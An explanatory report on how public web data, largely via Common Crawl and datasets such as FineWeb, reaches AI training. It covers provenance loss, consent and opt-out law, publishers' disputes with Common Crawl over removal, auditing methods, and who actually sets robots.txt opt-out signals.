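# Consent, provenance and removal in pooled public data used to train AI models

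## How public data reaches a model, and where consent and removal can apply

Developers train AI models, such as chatbots and image generators, on very large collections of text, code, images and sound, and much of that material comes from the public web. A good deal of it reaches them through web archives, dataset projects, data trusts and public bodies. These organisations are data intermediaries, which hold people's data and set or carry out the terms on which others use it. They assemble pooled data, meaning data from many people or sites in one collection that others can use. A contributor is anyone whose data is in the pool, whether or not they chose to put it there, and a trainer is whoever trains a model on it.

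Someone who posted a recipe ten years ago has usually never dealt with the company that now trains a model on it. Because an intermediary pooled the data, any agreement or objection has to reach the company through that intermediary's records. How much control the contributor keeps depends on who agreed to the use, what the intermediary recorded, how far a removal request reaches, and how much of this an outsider can check.

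### From a web page to model weights

On 15 October 2021, a web crawler run by Common Crawl fetched a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée from the British site of Allrecipes. Common Crawl is a non-profit that publishes regular snapshots of the open web. Most developers of language models use a web crawl that at least partly overlaps with these snapshots, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

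According to Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide, the raw archive files hold the crawler's request and the site's full response, including the page's HTML code. They also hold the page's address, the time of the visit, the server's IP address and a digest, which is a short code computed from the content that changes if the content changes. A separate set of files holds the page's plain text, along with the address, the date and a pointer to the raw record. These files leave out the HTML, so a licence that a site declares in its code but not in visible words can be lost. Anyone can download either version for free and without an account.

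Dataset projects then turn the archive into training text. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* contains about 18.5 trillion tokens (the words or parts of words that language models process) of English text from Common Crawl. The company's software drops pages from blocked sites, extracts the main text from the HTML, discards documents that do not look like English or that fail quality rules, and removes near-duplicates within each crawl. It also replaces email addresses and public IP addresses with dummy ones.

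The recipe became a 69-token record, which the *FineWeb Datasheet* prints as its example. The record still has the page's address, the crawl date and the path of the exact archive file. It has no field for an author or for the page's own licence; the only licence is the one Hugging Face put on the whole dataset. The text mentions a chef called Tony. He and the person who wrote the paragraph could find the record only by searching for its words or by already knowing the page's address.

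Duplicates make it harder to trace where a text came from and to remove it. When two sites carry the same text, deduplication discards one copy along with its address. A single address can also appear in many crawls. When the FineWeb team tried keeping only one document per address across all its crawls, 71.5% of the tokens disappeared, so each address had appeared three or four times on average, weighted by length. The team dropped the idea because it produced worse models. Anyone who wants a page removed from the collection has to get it removed from every crawl that contains it.

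*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a training pool that includes three datasets filtered separately from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Dolma 3 CC. Deduplication cut that pool by 11.6%, mostly because of overlap between the three. A page can therefore appear in several datasets with different maintainers, and a removal request to one maintainer does not remove the page from the other datasets.

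The trainer now mixes datasets and converts them into one long stream of tokens. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how this was done for a small language model with 1.6 billion parameters. About 80% of the 450-billion-token mix came from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and the rest was code and scientific text. The team relied on the filtering those projects had already done. Their software joined the documents end to end, with a separator after each, and cut the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. The recipe would fill less than 2% of one window. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) points out that standard tools for this step keep the boundaries between documents but discard the information about authors.

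Training feeds the model batches of windows and adjusts its parameters, or weights, a little after each batch. All documents affect the same weights. The finished file of weights contains no addresses or dates, and no entry for the recipe that anyone could look up and delete.

Part of the loss has an organisational cause. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, more than half of them in automotive AI. They found that teams were responsible for individual sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the chain that connects them.

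### How fine the record is

Provenance is the record of where an item came from, what terms it came with, and what anyone did to it afterwards. It can exist at four levels of detail, and the level determines what a trainer can do when a contributor asks to withdraw.

| Level | What the record identifies | What the trainer can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The collections in the training mix | A whole collection, or nothing |
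| Source | The site, file or code repository, ideally with its licence | Everything from that source |
| Record | The single document and, if the pipeline kept it, the author | That document |
| Token | The stretch of the token stream that a document became | That stretch, even after tokenisation |

Xue compared tracking provenance by dataset and by record, using 10,000 records made from Chinese Wikipedia pages. One person had contributed to 99 of them. If provenance were tracked only for the whole dataset, honouring that person's removal request would mean deleting all 10,000, about 101 times as many as necessary. For a maintenance bot that had contributed to 7,953 records, the factor was only 1.3. Deleting only one person's records would still delete other people's work, because every record in the test came from a page with several authors.

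Keeping the finer record slows processing by a tolerable amount. Xue's software slowed it by 1.3 to 4.0% in one common framework and by 2.1 to 19.0% in another. The more serious limit is that the software can preserve authorship only if the source already states it, as Wikipedia's edit history does. Users cannot add authorship afterwards to a dataset that lacks it, so the software would not help the writer of the recipe.

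### Three things that go by the name of consent

Copyright controls who may copy a work. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) explains that in the United States it arises automatically once somebody fixes an original work in tangible form. A copyright notice only announces the claim, and a licence grants specified rights to someone else. A page with no notice may therefore well be under copyright, and the lack of a licence does not mean that copying is permitted.

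The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have at least one of six legal bases for using information about an identifiable person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) covers these bases and their equivalents in other countries. Consent is one. Another is the organisation's legitimate interests, so a trainer can have a legal basis without having asked anybody. A copyright licence does not provide a legal basis, so a photographer who licenses a portrait does not thereby give the trainer one for using the sitter's personal data.

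Consent in the ordinary sense means that a person knew about a particular use and agreed to it, which is narrower than a licence or a legal basis. The ten or so people who recorded demonstrations for *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots, signed a form stating that the data would become public and giving an address for takedown requests. Platform terms are a much weaker case. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes agreements in which users "purportedly" consent to AI uses without being fully aware of it. A platform with such an agreement may hold a valid licence, and perhaps a legal basis, from people who would be surprised to hear that they had agreed. Some intermediaries, such as data trusts, exist partly to obtain consent in the ordinary sense on behalf of a group.

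### Opt-in, opt-out and two European rules

An opt-in rule lets a trainer use data only if the contributor agrees first, while an opt-out rule allows the use unless the contributor objects. The rules differ mainly in how they treat people who do neither. That includes most people whose words are in a web crawl, often because they didn't know there was anything to agree or object to.

European copyright law lets rightholders opt out of commercial data mining. The Copyright Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information". Article 4 (in *Measures to Adapt Exceptions and Limitations to the Digital and Cross-Border Environment*) requires member states to let miners copy works to which they have lawful access and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. This exception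 covers any purpose, including commercial ones, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*. It does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. Rightholders cannot opt out of a separate exception, Article 3, which covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

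Article 4 has no rule for copies made lawfully before a site reserved its rights. A site that reserves its rights in 2026 may have pages in archives from 2015, and intermediaries have had to decide for themselves how to handle those earlier copies.

Under Article 7 of the GDPR, as the EU adopted it in 2016, a person can withdraw consent at any time, though withdrawal does not make the earlier use unlawful. This right only helps where consent was the legal basis for using the data. If a trainer relies on legitimate interests instead, the person has to object under Article 21, and the trainer may be able to show overriding grounds for continuing. Article 17 gives a right to erasure on listed grounds, for example when a person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains, or when the use was unlawful. The right does not apply where erasure would seriously impair scientific research or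 archiving in the public interest. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it about the erasure request. Whether the duty to erase extends to a trained model is disputed.

### Where a removal request can land

A removal request can have four different targets, and success with one often leaves the others untouched.

Future collection is usually the simplest to control. A website can use robots.txt, a file for automated crawlers, to list what they may and may not fetch. A crawler that honours the file will skip a disallowed page on its next visit, but copies already collected will remain.

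Intermediaries vary in how they remove data from the master copy, the version they hold and distribute. HABIT's maintainers promise to take a participant's recordings off every mirror they control within fourteen business days. *SURGE* (2026), a dataset of social media posts, drops posts that users have deleted, but only when the next version comes out; each version has a log that counts the removal requests so far. For *MONET* (2026), a large collection of images for training image generators, the maintainers apply takedowns only to the latest version and leave older versions online so that researchers can reproduce earlier results. Hugging Face removed certain domains from FineWeb in January 2025 after a cease-and-desist notice, but previous versions remain available, according to the dataset's list of changes. Reproducibility is a real scientific need, but under these policies a "removed"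 item is absent from the current version and may still be available in the previous one.

Copies that other people have already downloaded are harder to remove, and HABIT's consent form states that nobody can recall them. *BabelFake* (2026), a set of face and voice recordings for deepfake research, has the same limit. Its makers work around it by giving access only to verified academic researchers, keeping a list of recipients, notifying them all when a participant withdraws, and requiring them by contract to delete the recordings. This means the dataset is not open, and the contract still depends on recipients honoring it. An openly downloadable archive has no such list. The history of LAION-5B, a collection of links to five billion captioned images, suggests how much this matters. Its makers withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released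 a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained influential models on the original, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) concludes from this that people will use a public dataset regardless of what its curators intended.

The last point at which data can be removed is the trained model. Retraining without the data is a clean solution but an expensive one. A cheaper option is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Unlearning methods need a list of exactly which records to forget, and often no such list exists because information about where the data came from is lost between the original page and the trained model. Even a precise list may not be enough. Xue supplied such lists for three Wikipedia contributors and applied a common unlearning method to a small model, which could still reconstruct between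 50% and 88% of the answers it was supposed to forget. These were single runs at fixed settings, so stronger unlearning might have worked better.

### What an audit can test

An audit is a check, by someone other than the developer, of whether a stated claim is true. Some claims cannot be checked by testing the model. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that querying a model cannot reveal whether the people in its training data consented. To check consent, an auditor has to examine the intermediary's documents or wait for a complaint. Claims about the data itself are easier to check, though they need quite different evidence.

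A model's output is poor evidence for even the most modest claim, that a given item was or was not in its training data. Shen and colleagues note that a model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, and can produce word for word a passage that was never in its training data. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a model's response to an item suggests it was trained on that item, is somewhat better. For audio models, *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) found the test unreliable on single recordings, but combining its weak signals across even a fairly small collection gave statistically significant evidence. A musician with a catalogue therefore has a better chance of showing that a model was trained on their work than one with a single track.

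*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the trainer's software writes a signed log entry at every update. Each entry contains a code computed from the batch of data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. Replaying randomly chosen updates catches a trainer whose log does not match what happened. On a model of two billion parameters, the system made training at most 1.19 times slower. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a protected program running on the trainer's own machine. Contributors who withdraw their data need to know whether it was really left out, but the system can defend against a false claim of omission only where the verifier can see the training data.

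A much stronger claim is that a published dataset is everything the model was trained on. Shen and colleagues rate this kind of completeness "very difficult" to verify, because an auditor who does not know what might be missing does not know what to test for. Donaghy and colleagues addressed this by making every step of training exactly repeatable. Ordinary training is not repeatable in this way because different chips add up long sums in different orders and round differently. They fixed the order, so anyone can rerun one of the 80,957 steps on a home computer and check that the result matches the published one bit for bit. Many volunteers could cover the whole run. If a step had used undisclosed data, its result would not match. The method took about five times as much computation as normal training, and it has to be in place from the start. It also proves nothing about what happened to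 the data before training. OPEN-1B's declared data came from other people's datasets, so its records of permission are whatever those datasets have.

The last claim is that removed data no longer affects the model. The best evidence would be a fresh training run, repeatable in the same way, on a dataset without the items or their duplicates. If the model has been through unlearning, an auditor can try to extract the text or run membership inference on it. Recovering the text would be evidence against the claim, but failing to recover it would show only that these particular attempts failed. Shen and colleagues caution that deleting information from a model gives no guarantee about what it will output.

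## Common Crawl and removal from a fixed web archive

FineWeb and many other training datasets take their text from Common Crawl's archive, so a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI training has good reason to start there. Since 2023, several publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their articles. Common Crawl agreed to some of the requests, but the articles stayed in its files, and the two sides now dispute whether it could have removed them.

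### What the archive stores and what the index stores

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. The November 2026 crawl has 2.2 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*, and the whole archive takes up more than 10 petabytes on Amazon's servers, according to its *About* page. Common Crawl does not ask site owners for permission first, but a site can block the crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt. The archive is only a sample of the web. The crawler generally takes a randomly selected part of a site, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

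The raw archive files store each page as the server sent it, in a container format called WARC. The format grew out of the experience of the Internet Archive and a group of national libraries (IIPC, *WARC 1.0*). It was released as an international standard in May 2009 (Oury, 2009, *WARC Implementation Guidelines 1.0*). A WARC file is a long sequence of records, with pages from unrelated sites next to each other.

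The index is a separate and much smaller set of files. An index entry gives a page's address and date, the name of the WARC file that holds it, and the exact position of the record in that file. A researcher who wants one newspaper's pages can look up its domain and download only those records. For the October 2016 crawl, Common Crawl listed 56,700 WARC files totaling 53.18 tebibytes after compression (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). The index was 0.2 tebibytes.

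If Common Crawl deletes a page's entry from the index, a search for its address finds nothing, but the text stays in the WARC file. Anyone can still download that file without consulting the index, because Common Crawl publishes a list of all the WARC files in each crawl. Dataset builders who process a whole crawl have no reason to look up single addresses. In some cases they don't need the index even to find a single page. The FineWeb entry for the Allrecipes page, for example, includes the path of the WARC file it came from. The separate plain-text files hold a second copy of the words, so a full removal would have to cover those too.

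### From the first requests to the registry

The New York Times sued OpenAI at the end of 2023 and said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early large language model. In connection with the lawsuit, the newspaper asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, and Common Crawl agreed (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

The Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for Danish rightholders, made a similar request on behalf of several media companies. On 2 September 2024, it announced in *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* that Common Crawl had stopped copying from the companies' websites and would review its existing datasets to remove the content it had already copied from them.

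Three months later, in a submission to a British government consultation on copyright and AI, Common Crawl (2024) argued that removal from the archive was "not the most effective way" to secure responsible behaviour. It distinguished the "point of ingestion", where an archive collects pages, from the "point of application", where a developer trains on them. It wanted the law to protect collection and to enforce opt-outs against developers.

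The position is coherent, but it requires developers to know who has opted out. At the time, they could not see objections sent by letter, so they could not tell a newspaper that had objected from one the crawler had never found. In April 2025 a user of Common Crawl's mailing list asked why certain sites were missing from the data. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl replied, in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025), that users "don't directly see" the publishers that had sent legal letters.

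On 17 September 2025, Common Crawl published its Opt-Out Registry, a public list of every legal opt-out request it had received. Common Crawl (2025) said that many downstream users were unaware of these requests.

### The Atlantic's findings and Common Crawl's reply

On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press account of the investigation, Common Crawl had told publishers that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Reisner found that articles from the Times and the Danish publishers were still in the archive, and the dates on the content files indicated that Common Crawl had not modified any of the files since 2016.

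The dates are strong evidence because Amazon's storage service does not let an owner edit part of a file. The owner has to replace the whole file, and the replacement gets a new date. If Common Crawl had cut even one article out of an old WARC file, the file's date would have changed.

Reisner also reported that the archive contains millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for. Many news sites send the full text to every visitor and rely on a script in the reader's browser to hide it. A crawler that saves the response without running the script keeps the whole article. Common Crawl denies going "behind paywalls". If this means that CCBot never logs in or breaks through a barrier, the denial and Reisner's finding can both be true.

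Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). It denied lying to publishers and wrote that it could not edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When it received a removal request, it filtered the affected addresses out of later crawls and made them inaccessible through its public tools and indices, which it called standard practice in large-scale web archiving. Its search tool had been returning "no captures" for addresses whose text was still in the files. Common Crawl said this result reflected how it generated the indices, and that it had not designed the tool to confirm removal for legal purposes.

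This explains the search results but not the percentages. If Common Crawl could not delete anything from existing files, it is unclear what was 80% complete. Perhaps the figures measured how many addresses it had hidden, but publishers who had asked it to remove old articles could hardly have guessed that.

### The letters of 2026

On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, wrote to Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta. Some of its members had been waiting more than two and a half years for their content to be removed, according to its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026). The Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' content on request, to prohibit the use of its archive for AI, and to warn users of the registry against unauthorised use of the listed publishers' content. It also pointed out that Common Crawl's terms of use reserve the right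 to remove any crawled content "at any time and for any reason", which suggests that removal is possible.

The letter included a long list of domains to add to the registry. The domains belonged to a group of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Common Crawl did act on this part of the letter, and by early June the registry had an entry from the Alliance with more than 900 news websites, as Tobitt reported.

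Lists of domains can miss related sites, though. One of the 20 publishers, People Inc., listed allrecipes.com, but the crème brûlée recipe in FineWeb came from the British site, whose domain is not on People Inc.'s list. A trainer who filtered FineWeb by the listed domains would keep the recipe.

A second trade body, Digital Content Next, went further in June with a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop scraping, keeping and sharing its members' protected content, and remove what it already had. It argued that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime", so publishers should not have to object at all. The trade body's lawyers also made a new allegation, that Common Crawl had in some instances confirmed it was complying with removal requests, then claimed after long delays that the cost of overcoming technical challenges prevented it. They were considering whether such statements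 amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. This is one side's description of private correspondence, and Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

Little has changed in public since then. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) wrote on 7 June that Common Crawl was still refining the registry and helping to develop open standards for expressing content preferences, but he did not mention removal. Common Crawl's blog kept announcing a new crawl every month, but up to early December 2026 it carried no headline about removals or the publishers' letters.

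Publishers appear not to have sued Common Crawl, but they have sued AI developers and, more recently, another intermediary, Brave Software, which is best known for its web browser. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reported the lawsuit by US newspapers in November. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave of acting as a "dealer" that sells scraped news to AI developers, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Common Crawl gives its archive away, so a ruling against Brave would not necessarily apply to it.

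### Could Common Crawl edit the files?

Common Crawl describes the files in its archive as "append-only and immutable once written". This is its own practice, and the WARC file format does not require it. The WARC standard sets out the layout of the records, so the owner of a file can replace it with a version that has one record fewer and still have a valid WARC file.

To delete a newspaper's articles, Common Crawl could use a complete index to find every record from the newspaper's domain, copy each affected WARC file without those records, and replace the original with the copy. Removing records shifts the position of everything after them in the file, so Common Crawl would also have to correct the index entries for other sites' pages. It could avoid this by overwriting each record with filler of the same length. It would also have to remove the articles from the derived text and metadata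 files, and from the copy of the April 2026 crawl that it has put on Hugging Face as an experiment.

As a rough estimate, one machine that copies a gigabyte per second would need about four months to go through 10 petabytes, so a hundred machines, which anyone can rent by the hour, would need a little over a day. Staff time would probably cost more than the computing, because somebody has to write the software, check the results and repeat the process for later requests, and Common Crawl has only about 18 staff. It could limit the work by collecting requests and processing them once or twice a year. This is still a real burden for a small non-profit, but the problem is one of money and priorities. Digital Content Next reports that Common Crawl said the work cost too much, and that explanation is therefore more plausible than the public one.

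Withdrawing whole files would be simpler but would remove far more data. Each file holds pages from many sites, and a large publisher's pages are spread over so many files that withdrawing all of those files could remove a large part of a crawl.

Common Crawl's concern about integrity is reasonable, because it offers users a cryptographic way to confirm that the data they download is exactly what it published, and a rewritten file would no longer match the original. But it could publish new digests of the rewritten files and a log of what it removed. The records of untouched pages would keep their own digests, so users could still verify every page that remained.

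Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, has the same conflict between permanence and removal. When its team finds a takedown request legitimate, it removes the data from the main archive, according to Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors*. Software Heritage's *Using swh-alter* describes the software built for this purpose, which removes the chosen repositories and everything they refer to, except objects that something else in the archive still needs. The software also saves a recovery bundle so the team can reverse a mistaken removal. The deletion does not spread automatically to mirrors of the archive, whose operators have to review each case under their own laws.

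Common Crawl's claim that hiding pages is standard practice has some support. In 2018, Gizmodo's *When the Internet Archive Forgets* reported that the Wayback Machine hid a site's entire history from the public if the site blocked the Internet Archive's crawler. But readers can normally reach pages in the Wayback Machine only through its own website. Web archives rarely share their WARC files even with one another, according to *The Disintegration Loops* (2026), so hiding a page there keeps the public from reading it. Common Crawl gives its WARC files to everyone, so hiding a page leaves its text available to AI developers, the users the publishers want to stop.

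### The case for an intact archive

Immutability is a design choice, but there are serious arguments for it. More than 12,000 research papers cite Common Crawl, and researchers who want to repeat an earlier measurement need the same files. A study of how online news changed between 2015 and 2025 would give misleading results if large publishers dropped out of the old crawls, because the remaining sites would not be a fair sample.

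Deletion on request can also be abused. Archives have no complete register of copyright owners to check claims against, and a company or politician may simply want to remove an embarrassing page. Gizmodo complained that people who wanted to avoid accountability had standardised ways of erasing their past from the Wayback Machine.

Outside checks on AI training depend on old crawls as well. Reisner could show that the articles were still in the archive because anyone can inspect the files. Google built C4, a widely used training dataset, from a single crawl in 2019. Anyone checking what Google's filters kept and removed needs that crawl in its original state.

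These arguments support keeping the text somewhere more strongly than they support letting everyone download it. Common Crawl could replace a deleted article with a short record of its address, date, digest and reason for removal, and keep the original for researchers under restricted access. Anyone who already had a copy of the article could use the digest to prove it was genuine. Trainers would lose access to the text, but historians and auditors could still consult it. This would cost at least as much as any other way of rewriting the files, and someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

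Common Crawl would prefer that trainers apply the opt-outs, which would leave linguists and other users unaffected. Trainers could also apply them to copies already downloaded, which deletion from the archive cannot recall. But every trainer would have to cooperate. In the same British submission, Common Crawl estimated that it supplies 70 to 90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. If that is right, deletion from its archive would affect more future training runs than any single developer's decision to respect opt-outs.

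Publishers also suspect that Common Crawl has become too close to the AI industry. The News/Media Alliance calculated that donors close to generative AI companies or data brokers provided more than 60% of the funds donated in 2024. Common Crawl had already said that donations from such organisations cover a small fraction of its operating needs and do not give any donor control over what it removes. Both accounts of the funding could be accurate, because the Alliance measured a share of donations and Common Crawl described a share of operating needs.

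### What the registry changes for users of the data

Model trainers have no duty to act on the registry. When Common Crawl launched the registry, it wrote that it wanted to "alert" users to material whose owners had asked for exclusion from its crawls, but it did not tell users not to use the material. The News/Media Alliance complained that the registry was one of 27 items at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page and contained no warning against using the listed content.

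Common Crawl's terms of use impose the same duties on users whether or not a site is listed. An older version of Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* summarised these duties as not republishing the data unless fair use allows it and not using it for anything illegal. The 2026 terms that the Alliance quotes also require users to cover Common Crawl's losses from claims that arise from AI training or copyright infringement, which leaves the legal risk with the trainer. The registry may increase that risk somewhat, since a trainer that uses a listed publisher's articles will find it harder to argue that it did not know about the objection.

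Datasets built from earlier crawls are separate copies, so they do not change when Common Crawl adds a site to the registry. C4, for example, comes from a crawl made in 2019, so the end of crawling in 2024 removed nothing from it. The Rights Alliance noted, in the announcement that reported its success with Common Crawl, that people downloaded C4 from Hugging Face almost 200,000 times in July and August 2024.

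For many model trainers, a derived dataset of this kind matters more than the archive. At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. The foundation recommends that AI developers support dedicated intermediaries to filter Common Crawl transparently and continuously update their versions. No such arrangement connects the registry to the existing datasets. Hugging Face removed certain domains from FineWeb eight months before the registry existed. A publisher that CCBot no longer visits will be absent from any new crawls that Hugging Face adds to FineWeb, but its older pages will remain in the dataset unless Hugging Face filters them out.

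A trainer could apply the current registry to old crawls before training, as the developers of the language model Apertus did with later robots.txt files. Such a filter would still miss copies on other sites. For example, the Associated Press is on the registry, but if a local newspaper that isn't on the registry has republished an Associated Press story, the story stays in the training data under the newspaper's web address.

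## Who sets web opt-out signals and what they express

Few site owners write to Common Crawl to object to AI training. Most who object do so on their own websites, usually in robots.txt. European copyright law treats a valid objection as the rightholder's decision, but a robots.txt file applies to a web address. The person who controls the address may not have made the work that appears there, and may not have written the file either.

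### What a line in robots.txt records

Robots.txt lets a site owner give instructions to crawlers by name. The owner can block GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, and still allow Google's search crawler. In its original form, the file covers only fetching, not what anyone may do with a page afterwards. The owner also has to know each crawler's name and add new ones as they appear.

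Later signals are more specific. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025. A site adds a line to robots.txt with separate values for search, AI answers and training, so it can allow search but refuse training. With the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), a site can reserve its rights over text and data mining in a separate file, in the server's response or in a tag on the page.

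Online-shop platforms, hosting companies and content management systems generate robots.txt files for their customers, and many site owners never look at the settings. One change to a template can alter thousands of files. In *Who sets the consent signal*, Lawenda (2026) uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users.

### Who wrote the opt-outs on five national webs

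To find out how common this is, Lawenda crawled the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded, reaching 3,445,751 sites in October 2026. Common Crawl's lists cover only 13% to 31% of the registered domains in these countries, so Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the full Slovak register, of which 7,787 answered.

A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt barred a known generative-AI crawler from the whole site, or if it carried a Content Signal against training, a TDMRep reservation or a "noai" tag. Plain-language objections in a few standard files also counted. A rule that barred all crawlers did not, because it names no AI use. Lawenda then compared each robots.txt file with the templates of known vendors and looked for identical files on different sites. The random Slovak sample had 335 opt-outs:

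| Who set the signal | How Lawenda recognised it | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| A platform or host, by default | The file matches a template that contains the opt-out unless the owner changes it | 101 (30%) |
| The owner, with a vendor's switch | The file matches a template whose opt-out the owner turns on | 47 (14%) |
| Probably a plugin or a copied list | The same file is on at least two sites and matches no template | 31 (9%) |
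| The owner or an unidentified tool | The file is unique to the site | 156 (47%) |

On the much larger Common Crawl lists, 45,837 sites (1.3%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Most of that difference came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, whose template produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. Without that template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84% and the Slovak rate would fall from 2.94% to 0.88%.

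Strong evidence indicates that Shoptet made this choice, not the shop owners. Lawenda checked archived files from 25 shops, and in 23 of them the line appeared between captures in August and September 2026, as one would expect from a single software release. When a trial shop opened in November, its settings page was already filled in to allow search, refuse training and leave AI answers unset.

About 60% of the Czech Shoptet shops had the line. Most of the others had no Content Signal. The reason is unclear, but the default may not have reached every existing shop, since it seems unlikely that so many owners had found and cleared the setting within two months. On IdoSell, a Polish platform that also opts shops out by default, 95% of shops had the platform's opt-out. Hardly any owners turn on an opt-out when they have to do it themselves. At most 2.1% of the sites behind Cloudflare in any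 of the five countries used its ready-made robots.txt, and 0.19% of Squarespace sites used the equivalent setting.

One default produced about three quarters of opt-outs among the Czech and Slovak sites on Common Crawl's lists, but all vendor defaults together produced 30% in the random Slovak sample. The lists miss many sites whose owners acted to opt out, because a site that bars CCBot rarely gets into a list that CCBot compiled. Cloudflare's ready-made file bars CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from the list. The random sample is therefore a better guide to how often owners choose for themselves, although it covers only Slovakia.

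Even the random sample probably overstates how often owners made the decision themselves, since 43% of the files unique to one site looked machine-generated. Some intermediaries also block AI crawlers inside their networks, and those blocks don't appear in the files Lawenda collected. Nobody has asked the shop owners whether they know about the setting.

### Why published blocking rates differ so much

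Longpre and colleagues drew attention to these signals in 2024 with *Consent in Crisis*, an audit of the websites behind the training datasets C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb. They reported that websites were increasingly restricting AI training. According to Lawenda, they found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same datasets.

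Newer counts differ widely. Lawenda cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), who found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites blocked GPTBot completely. IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, tracks about 500 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Of these, 38.1% block GPTBot and 41.3% block CCBot. About half block no AI crawlers, and a quarter block more than twenty.

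| Sites counted | Source | What counts as an opt-out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 largest sources of text in three datasets | Longpre and colleagues | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 26.5% |
| Random domains from the same datasets | Longpre and colleagues | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 3.4% |
| Million most popular sites | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Full block of GPTBot | 10.6% |
| About 500 news publishers | IPTC | Full block of GPTBot | 38.1% |
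| Listed sites in five countries | Lawenda | Any signal against AI training | 0.70–3.82% |
| Random Slovak domains | Lawenda | Any signal against AI training | 4.30% |

These counts use different sites and definitions, so they cannot show how much blocking has grown since 2024. They do show that prominent sites opt out far more often than ordinary ones. In Lawenda's data, sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites. This may be because large publishers have the staff to deal with crawlers, and some small sites may also want AI search tools to find them. Because a few prominent sites supply a lot of the text, trainers can lose a much larger share of text than of sites.

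Signals on the same site are also inconsistent. IPTC found that 86% of the publishers that bar GPTBot also bar Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but only 4% have a TDMRep file. An AI developer that checked only for TDMRep would miss nearly all of these objections.

### When the site operator does not own the work

Images show most clearly that the person who controls a file may have little connection to the person who made the work. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* examines CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions taken from Common Crawl. The study used two samples with English captions, the larger of which had 47.7 million images that were still downloadable.

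The researchers found a copyright notice for 2.55% of the sampled images, which suggests that about 122 million images in the full collection have one. Most of the notices were in the image file's metadata, where someone looking at the web page would not see them. Watermarks were more common, appearing on 106 (11%) of the 955 images the researchers checked by hand. The best of four software detectors caught only 59% of the watermarked images, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark.

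The researchers also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, but only 3.2% came from sites that also rule out AI use in their terms. Watermarks are often added by the photographer or an agency, while whoever runs the site sets the terms and robots.txt, so these notices can express the wishes of different people.

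The study did not directly count how often the site operator and the owner are different people. The closest figures cover images from the top 50 domains, where 27.1% came from content delivery networks and 18.6% from website hosting services. Close to half therefore came from companies that mainly store or deliver other people's files. The researchers also counted anyone who put an image on a page as its owner, so a shop that uses a manufacturer's photograph counts as the owner, and the study cannot detect that kind of mismatch.

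CommonPool makes the problem worse because it records the address of each image file but not that of the page where the image appeared. Someone training a model who tries to check the terms may find only those of the file's host, such as Amazon, which don't show what the photographer or the page's publisher wanted.

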